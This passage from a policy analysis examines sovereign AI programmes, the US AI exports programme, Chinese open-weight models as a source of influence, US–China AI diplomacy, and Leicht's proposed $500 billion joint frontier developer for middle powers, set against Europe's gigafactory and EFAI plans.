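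The programme may not add many sales either. Salesforce, which sells business software, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (June 2026) urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

Americans must generally own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind a model. In exceptional cases, the department can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. SK Telecom could provide the model in a package for South Korea but not in one for Indonesia. The rules are looser for open-weight models, since a package can include a foreign one if an American-controlled company deploys, adapts and supports it.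 SK Telecom's A.X K1 has open weights, so an American company could sell Indonesia a service built on it, and SK Telecom might earn nothing.

### What partners want instead

Governments want assurance that Washington won't later change the terms of the American offer. In CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), Pablo Chavez notes that partners under this offer decide how a system is configured and which rules govern its use, while the chips, frontier models and cloud services stay American. The partners therefore remain dependent in the way that led many of them to pursue sovereign AI.

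At a summit in Delhi in February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios advised countries to adopt the best available components now "while your national champions work to develop their own", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. This is sensible advice if the components keep working, but the June suspension gave countries reason to doubt that they will.

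The November announcement had a similar problem. On the day the department named its consortia, it also tightened its rules on advanced chips. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists five countries newly covered by licence requirements: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Washington had grounds for concern, since Chinese firms had been using advanced chips remotely through a company based in Singapore. But the new rules also made it harder for buyers in countries such as Indonesia to order from the consortia.

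A CNAS commentary concludes that full adoption of American AI abroad is "neither realistic nor wise as a policy goal", because even close allies won't accept that much dependence. It wants Washington to make access predictable, transparent and reliable, and to help partners build their own capacity with American technology. The commentary doesn't explain how to make a promise of access binding. A contract that compensates customers if access is cut off would probably reassure governments more than another statement of intent.

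### Chinese open weights as influence

Chinese models can reach sovereign projects without a government programme to offer them. A team in Bangkok can download Alibaba's Qwen, train it further on Thai text and release the result as a Thai model without Alibaba's approval. CNAS finds Chinese base models in six countries, and its count leaves out other uses, such as the Qwen model that graded Apertus's answers.

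Free Chinese models also weaken the commercial case for starting new programmes, Brookings argues, because a government that can get a near-frontier model for almost nothing has less reason to spend heavily on another general-purpose one. A country that accepts this reasoning saves money but relies on Chinese developers to keep releasing their models.

A base model gives its developer some influence. Engineers learn its tools and quirks, which makes the same developer's next version the easiest upgrade. The adapted model may also keep some of the original's political slant, and the developer decides which sizes and languages to offer next. But the developer earns nothing from a ministry that runs the weights on its own machines, and has no control over the service. Chatham House therefore judges that middle powers are much better off relying on foreign open models than on closed ones, though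 it still considers this a form of dependence.

The cost of switching models limits this influence. Continuing to pre-train a 70-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens costs roughly $300,000 at autumn 2026 rental prices. A Thai team unhappy with Qwen could redo its work on Google's Gemma for that sum plus several months of staff time and testing. As long as another developer offers a comparable open model, Alibaba could not extract much more than this from the team.

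Beijing's power is over models that have not yet been published. The export rules it proposed in October could let it withhold those models and stop Chinese engineers from helping foreign projects. That would hurt Thailand less than Kazakhstan, whose AlemLLM reportedly started from a proprietary Chinese model, or Saudi Arabia, which hired MiniMax to build humain-m3. Users of hosted Chinese services could lose access as quickly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

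If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing open models, it would also lose this leverage, because projects would move to American or European base models and have little reason to return. The threat is serious only if American and European developers have also stopped publishing good weights, so Beijing's leverage from open models depends partly on decisions at Google, Nvidia and Mistral.

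Under the American programme, the Commerce Department will not approve a consortium that uses open-weight models from Chinese developers. The wording does not make clear whether a Thai or Emirati model fine-tuned from Qwen counts as Chinese. If it does, a government with such a national model would have to leave it out of any American package.

### What moves between the two powers

Whether a sovereign programme weakens the United States, helps China or does neither depends mostly on what it runs on.

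| A government's choice | What the American side keeps | What the Chinese side gains |
|---|---|---|
| American model through an API | Revenue, records of use, power to cut off access | Nothing |
| National model trained on Nvidia chips | Chip sales, control over the next chips | Nothing, unless the team learns from Chinese models |
| Chinese open weights on Nvidia chips | Chip sales, control over the next chips | Familiar tools, a say over the next base model |
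| Chinese open weights on Huawei chips | Little | The same, plus chip sales and control over the next chips |

The table supports Chavez and his colleagues' view that most programmes only move dependence from one American layer to another. The United States loses its main source of control, the supply of chips, only in the last row. The Hindustan Times article *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reports that Huawei has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, which may explain why the American programme sets a minimum share for hardware.

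The opposing view is that hedging forces both powers to offer better terms. On the American side, the best evidence is that the offer has changed. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced in Delhi that partner countries' own AI companies could join American packages, and the Commerce Department wrote a version of this into its April rules. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* interprets the U.S. speech at the summit as a sign that Washington will fit its technology to local constraints.

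But the programme dates from 2025, and its stated purpose was to compete with America's adversaries. The April notice already included the option of buying single layers, so that option can't be a response to allies' anger over the June suspension. Countries with their own models also don't appear to get better treatment. Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand all have national language models, and the November chip rule still covered them. In the same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promised exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars to a Gulf state with gas and money to offer.

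China has moved both to share its models and to restrict them. MiniMax trained a model on Saudi Arabia's order and agreed to let HUMAIN publish the weights, which is more than any American frontier developer has offered a foreign government with its leading models. Beijing then proposed restricting exports of the largest models. In July, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members, and Washington responded with a draft letter demanding exclusive loyalty. Both governments seem to be influenced more by the threat of losing customers to each other than by the prospect of losing them to sovereign models such as Apertus or A.X K2. Saudi Arabia gets offers from both because it can pay and has not committed itself to either, whereas Abu Dhabi has committed itself to Washington.

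The programmes are also small compared with the direct chip trade between the two powers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That is more than 570 times the number of chips in the H200 cluster that trained A.X K1, and the 43,000 approved for Baidu alone would make 28 such clusters. Not all of the approved chips were delivered, as Nvidia says it shipped only limited numbers before it stopped. Still, one American licensing decision can shift the balance of computing power more than any national model programme has.

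### Whether a model earns a say in the rules

Diplomacy so far gives little support to Narayan's hope that home-built technology would earn Britain a greater say, because only the United States and China have taken part in the most important talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) describes a channel for AI safety agreed at the same meeting.

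Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, also claims a deal on safety management. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, which fits better with Bessent's account.

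In the past, owning a powerful technology has not guaranteed a country a place in talks between rival powers. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union wanted to count British and French nuclear missiles in its negotiations with the United States over intermediate-range weapons. Neither Britain nor France joined the negotiations, and the 1987 treaty left their missiles out. Their working arsenals gave them a much stronger claim to attention than a language model two years behind the frontier would give a country today.

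Wider forums offer little either. American officials rejected global AI governance at the Delhi summit, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, and Trump opposed global rules again in Shenzhen. Beijing's new organisation offers a place in discussions, but the United States, where leading developers are based, is absent from them. Britain probably has more influence through its AI Security Institute than it would through a national model.

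### Pace, safety and additional contenders

Proposals to slow frontier development, widely debated in 2026, raise the question of who would have to agree, because an agreement on pace holds only while nobody outside it can overtake the members. If American and Chinese developers stopped at 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score in September, and outsiders kept gaining 15 points a year, a national model at 147 would catch up in 16 months and one at 162 in four.

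Today's sovereign programmes would hardly disturb a one-year pause in frontier AI development agreed by the United States and China. They might even slow down, since they learn from stronger models and a pause would stop the supply of new ones. However, researchers and chips idled by the pause could move to countries outside it. If a sovereign programme were close to the frontier, the two powers would have to include it, pressure it to stop or accept a much shorter pause.

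Each extra member also makes an agreement more fragile. If each party has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, and the parties decide independently, a pact between two has an 81 percent chance of holding and a pact among five has a 59 percent chance. In practice, the decisions would not be independent, because one suspected breach gives everyone else a reason to cheat. Inspectors would also have more data centres to check.

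Additional frontier contenders could help in one way, by supplying evaluators and inspection sites that neither the United States nor China controls. But a country can train good evaluators by building smaller models or testing other people's, so this is a weak argument for another entrant at the frontier.

Agreements on safety could affect sovereign programmes more than agreements on pace would. Washington has withheld models with strong cyber abilities, and Beijing has proposed controls on its largest models. If the two governments agreed to keep dangerous capabilities out of published weights, countries that hedge by using models from both would lose both sources. An exemption for models below a set level of ability would probably cover every sovereign model trained from scratch so far, but not the stronger base models and teacher models that their successors will need.

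## Pooling money and computing power for a frontier attempt

In *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026), Leicht and Ball advised middle powers to leave building models to others and compete at using frontier AI. Four months later, just after Fable 5 became unavailable, Leicht concluded in *The Moonshot* that if this advice failed because the US government withheld models that proved decisive, a group of middle powers would need a joint frontier developer costing about $500 billion over four years.

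### Leicht's design

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia and leave an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He doubts those three would join reliably, since they need American security guarantees. Other states could pay for access to the models without getting a vote.

About seven founders with proven research judgement would run the project as a private company, because Leicht knows of no other structure that has produced frontier models. Each member government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company and keep officials out of its technical work. The company would take over teams from developers such as Mistral and Cohere, but not their management, since neither developer has come close to the frontier.

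| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing developers' teams and technology | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid connections and power plants | $13 billion |
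| Access to American AI agents | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht calls the computing figures his "best guess" and claims only that they have the right order of magnitude. He assumes the project needs about as much computing power as one major American laboratory has already scheduled. That is about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips, which include the B200, and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power.

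The power figure agrees fairly well with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for large clusters, which implies 3.9 to 5.4 gigawatts for 3 million chips. The price looks high. The 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE was quoted at $30 billion, and at that rate 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $150 billion to $180 billion. But Leicht adds a premium for inexperienced builders in a crowded market, and the Emirati figure may leave out some equipment. His staff costs are also rough. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but four years of those salaries would cost less than $5 billion.

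To keep members from leaving, Leicht wants them to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irrevocably at the start. A member that left would lose its share of the company. Suppose a country owes $50 billion, a tenth of the total, in four equal instalments. If it gives the project a 20 percent chance of producing a company worth $1 trillion, its one-tenth stake has an expected value of $20 billion. After one instalment it still owes $37.5 billion, so on money alone it should leave. If it had paid 60 percent at the start, it would owe only $20 billion and gain nothing by leaving. But collecting 60 percent from everyone means raising $300 billion in the first year.

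Leicht presents the essay both as a plan and as a possible *reductio ad absurdum* showing that nobody would ever do this. He ends by predicting that "none of this will happen" in the real world. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. That is a little unfair to Leicht, who still recommends access deals and better use of foreign models. But a government that accepts his estimate of the cost has no obvious smaller first step.

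### The price against national income

The EU, Canada and Australia together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.5 percent of their output. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would bring the share below 0.4 percent. Lawfare puts both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at about 0.4 percent of American output a year. The EU authorised about €800 billion of borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund, so Europe could afford this.

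Raising the money would be legally and politically difficult. Brookings notes that the EU's long-term budget requires unanimity, new sources of revenue need ratification in every member state, and repayment of the pandemic borrowing begins in 2028. Opponents would probably also go to court to challenge common borrowing for a new purpose.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026, nearly six times the project's yearly budget. Those companies serve billions of customers, so a single AI developer is a fairer comparison. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic implies spending of about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, compared with roughly $70 billion to $75 billion for the project. But if Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will exceed the project's yearly average by early 2027.

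In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht expects every six months of delay in starting to add about $100 billion to the project's cost, which would already be about $600 billion by December 2026.

### What Europe has started

The largest public computing plan in the EU, the gigafactory programme, opened for bids on 30 July. The EU and 18 member states will buy computing time in up to seven new data centres from the consortia that build them. Each site must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI facilities, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) cites the German research ministry's figure of more than 100,000 processors per site.

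Seven such sites would hold about 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Leicht's project needs, and many companies, universities and public bodies would share them. Public funding is up to €10 billion ($12 billion), half from the EU and half from member states, and the EU hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. In February 2025, it had aimed to put €20 billion of public money into the gigafactories.

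Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available now, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which is based on reporting by the news site Reporter. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments are still negotiating. The public money pays only for chips, so investors must cover buildings, staff and electricity.

No construction has begun, and the EU has not chosen any sites. It has extended the bidding deadlines to 30 December for the larger centres and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. It expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the centres running within 18 months of that.

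Some bidders have become more cautious. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a consortium that would spread one gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, but says Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics. On 3 December, Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* cited a Handelsblatt report that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a bid led by the builder Hochtief. Industry experts told Reporter that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also objected to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and inference, because about 70 percent of current customer demand is for inference.

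A gigafactory could still support a serious training run if one developer had all of it. At the speed per chip that SK Telecom planned for A.X K2, 100,000 chips would match Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute in about four months, or about eight under the equal split. But the first site is unlikely to open before 2028, about three years after Grok 4 came out.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closer to a joint laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a way to combine public computing power with private investment. The participating states would own a non-profit research company through a shared public consortium. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*,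 it is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI's resources are worth just over €1 billion, or about one four-hundredth of Leicht's budget. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that €800 million of this will come from private partners over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retailer. The seven states are also considering 100 million chip-hours a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. On H200-class chips at the speed the Apertus team reached, a year's allowance would be about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

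More money may follow in 2028. The Commission wants an equity fund of about €50 billion for AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies, but CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum* notes that the proposal has no fixed budget. In November, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists asked for a separate AI allocation in the next long-term budget, warning that anything governments leave out now will not exist before 2035 (IO+, *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget*, 2026).

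### National laboratories that could merge later

Features and Targets proposes national laboratories that would be linked by informal agreements and might later merge. This arrangement would avoid a difficult treaty at the start and postpone disputes over who pays and who benefits. The network would be looser than Leicht's project, and also cheaper because the laboratories would only try to improve on the best open-weight models.

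The network would spread compute thinly, as South Korea's contest does. At the same 14-fold growth rate, five laboratories with equal shares of the compute would each be about seven months further behind than one laboratory with all of it. Sharing data and experimental results would recover some of that time. Merging the laboratories would also become harder as each acquired its own managers, customers and political supporters.

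The Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes a multinational partnership from the start, and warns that the countries will become more dependent if they wait. The network is easier to start, but it can lead to the frontier only if governments agree to merge while they can still afford the attempt.

### Chips and American pressure

Leicht's project would need about 750,000 American chips a year. He expects Washington to consider blocking the sales, since it has already restricted models trained on such chips, but he is counting on Nvidia's influence with the administration. American officials might also dismiss the project as hopeless and allow the sales. The volume alone is not an obstacle, because by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved even more chips, though of an older generation, for companies with Chinese ties.

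This protection weakens as the project succeeds, because a European model close to the frontier would give American officials a reason to stop chip deliveries. A late cut-off would hurt less than an early one. If deliveries ran evenly for two years and then stopped, the project would keep 1.5 million chips, with roughly twice the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI today. Its American rivals would move to newer chips, so its position would gradually worsen.

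Leicht's proposed threat to withhold chipmaking machines and materials would be much stronger if South Korea joined, because it is a leading maker of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The countries that could best protect the project are therefore among those Leicht thinks least likely to join.

Washington could also approach members one at a time, offering data centres and exemptions from export controls. In response, Leicht proposes locking in the members' money and starting with a small, committed group. He adds that another episode like the Fable 5 suspension could bring in more countries. The EU's recent behaviour is not encouraging. Brookings reports that it joined the American-led Pax Silica in June, after France first opposed the idea. The draft American letter against "duplicative" initiatives came out less than two months later.

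### People, speed and sites

Leicht would hire about 3,000 technical staff, mostly from frontier companies, and pay them an average of more than $3 million a year. The project could not offer shares that might soon be very valuable, so it would have to pay in cash and compensate recruits for the shares they gave up. Recruits would bring their former employers' methods, which he considers the quickest way to catch up.

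Money may not be enough to recruit the staff. Leicht himself cites Meta, which offered researchers enormous pay packages and still had a troubled laboratory in June. He hopes that respected scientists from the member countries will join for patriotic reasons and attract others. That is plausible for a few leaders but less so for 3,000 engineers. American companies could also raise pay when the project starts recruiting.

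The timetable is the most doubtful part. Leicht expects a rough first model within months of the first clusters starting up, and a frontier model within about two years of launch if things go well. To have 5 to 6 gigawatts in four years, the members would need to add 1.25 to 1.5 gigawatts a year. Abu Dhabi, with central planning and plentiful energy, aims to add 1 gigawatt a year and has not yet reached that pace. In France, the Japanese investor SoftBank plans a first phase of 3.1 gigawatts by 2031, according to Nandlall's *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*.

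Leicht replies that several countries can build at once. Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia have renewable power, and France and Finland have nuclear plants. He also recalls that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. But Germany was responding to an immediate shortage that voters could feel. Until the data centres were ready, researchers would work on rented chips and on public supercomputers that Leicht would take from the scientists who use them now.

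Industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States, Nandlall says, but even at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 5.5 gigawatts all year would cost less than $7 billion.

Every member would want part of the construction. Brookings describes EU governments competing over where computing centres go, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. Leicht accepts that sites will be spread out to some extent and budgets $80 billion for cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and compensation for people the project harms.

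The project could still succeed with its chips divided among several sites if each site is large. Six sites would have 500,000 chips each. At SK Telecom's planned speed per chip, one of them could match the estimated compute of Grok 4's training run in just over three weeks, while the others ran experiments. Dividing the same chips among 30 sites would be much more damaging, so the members would have to turn down most of the regions that applied.

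### Paying for the second model

Leicht writes that a frontier model "helps for about three months". American developers fund the next one with sales revenue and investors' money, whereas the project would begin with little besides government contracts. His $500 billion would cover reaching the frontier, and the members would have to keep paying until revenue from customers covered the cost of staying there.

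Leicht would start with governments and high-security companies as customers and then, if necessary, use protectionist rules to steer other firms towards the project's models. He admits that this would harm those firms if the models were poor. If the models were good, the project would have privileged access to a huge market and could also sell to countries that distrust both American and Chinese suppliers. This plan works only if the project has already managed to build good models.

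If the attempt failed, the members could probably recover some of their money by renting out their data centres. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one large cluster. The members would be less likely to recover the $65 billion for staff or the $80 billion of political payments.

### The Airbus comparison

The Oxford blueprint cites Airbus as a precedent, and Leicht borrows its ownership model, in which governments take the early risk and own part of the result. French and German companies founded Airbus in 1970 with government support. Britain had withdrawn in 1969, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings, and Britain rejoined in 1979. A joint project can therefore survive a member's departure if the remaining members keep paying and the supplier keeps working. Airbus also built a good product despite dividing the work for political reasons,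 with parts made in several countries and flown to Toulouse for assembly.

Airbus depended on American technology too. Its first airliner, the A300, used General Electric engines. In 1972 the US government stopped General Electric from exporting the core of a new engine it wanted to develop with the French company Snecma. Richard Nixon relented after meeting the French president, Georges Pompidou, in 1973, and the engine later powered many Airbus A320s. This supports Leicht's hope that an American supplier with money at stake can help change policy.

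The comparison with Airbus fails on timing, as those with POSCO and Galileo did, because AI models become outdated much faster than airliners. The A320 entered service in 1988, twenty years after Boeing's 737, and still became one of the best-selling airliners. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, and manufacturers rarely bring out completely new ones. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded.

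Airlines also wanted a second strong supplier as American manufacturers left the market, whereas AI buyers already have several. Government support for Airbus led to a trade dispute with the United States that lasted from 2004 until a truce in 2021. Leicht's project would face the same pressure from the US government, which now also controls the project's supply of chips.

### Betting on another approach

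Europe could look for a method that needs less money instead of trying to match American spending. EFAI plans to work on new learning methods, simulation and models of the physical world that predict how a scene changes after an action. Leicht names two other laboratories that hope to find a new approach: AMI, which the French scientist Yann LeCun co-founded, and LawZero, which the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. If today's method reaches a limit, the leaders' clusters and accumulated experience may be worth less, and a newcomer that had spent a few billion dollars could start almost level with them.

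Leicht regards such work as a reasonable part of a larger portfolio but a poor substitute for a project with a clear route to the frontier. Nobody knows whether a better method exists or whether it would beat current models at the tasks that matter most. If one exists, he expects one of the American companies to find it, because they have the chips to test far more ideas.

A discovery by a European team would not be decisive either. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built the first widely popular chatbot on it. OpenAI was the smaller company, which is encouraging for newcomers, but the discovery gave Google no lasting lead. EFAI intends to practise open science and has not yet set rules for publishing its methods and weights. If it published a method that cut training costs tenfold, American developers could use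 it too, and they would still have far more chips.

European developers would benefit most from a discovery if they could scale it up before others copied it. EFAI's proposed 11,400 chips would hardly be enough for that. Governments could prepare by reserving a large block of gigafactory computing time for whichever method worked. No such arrangement exists, and it would require the EU to favour one laboratory over hundreds of other applicants.

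On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, recommended a different use for the money. According to Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*, he wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5 percent to 15 percent by 2030, but to concentrate on industry, engineering and science instead of only on the largest models. Brookings favours robots and industrial systems for similar reasons. However, China accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, so Brookings advises middle powers to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where the operator's legal jurisdiction can matter more than price. Brookings thinks even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Much of that would pay for deployment in factories and public services, and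 the systems could run on open-weight models from abroad.
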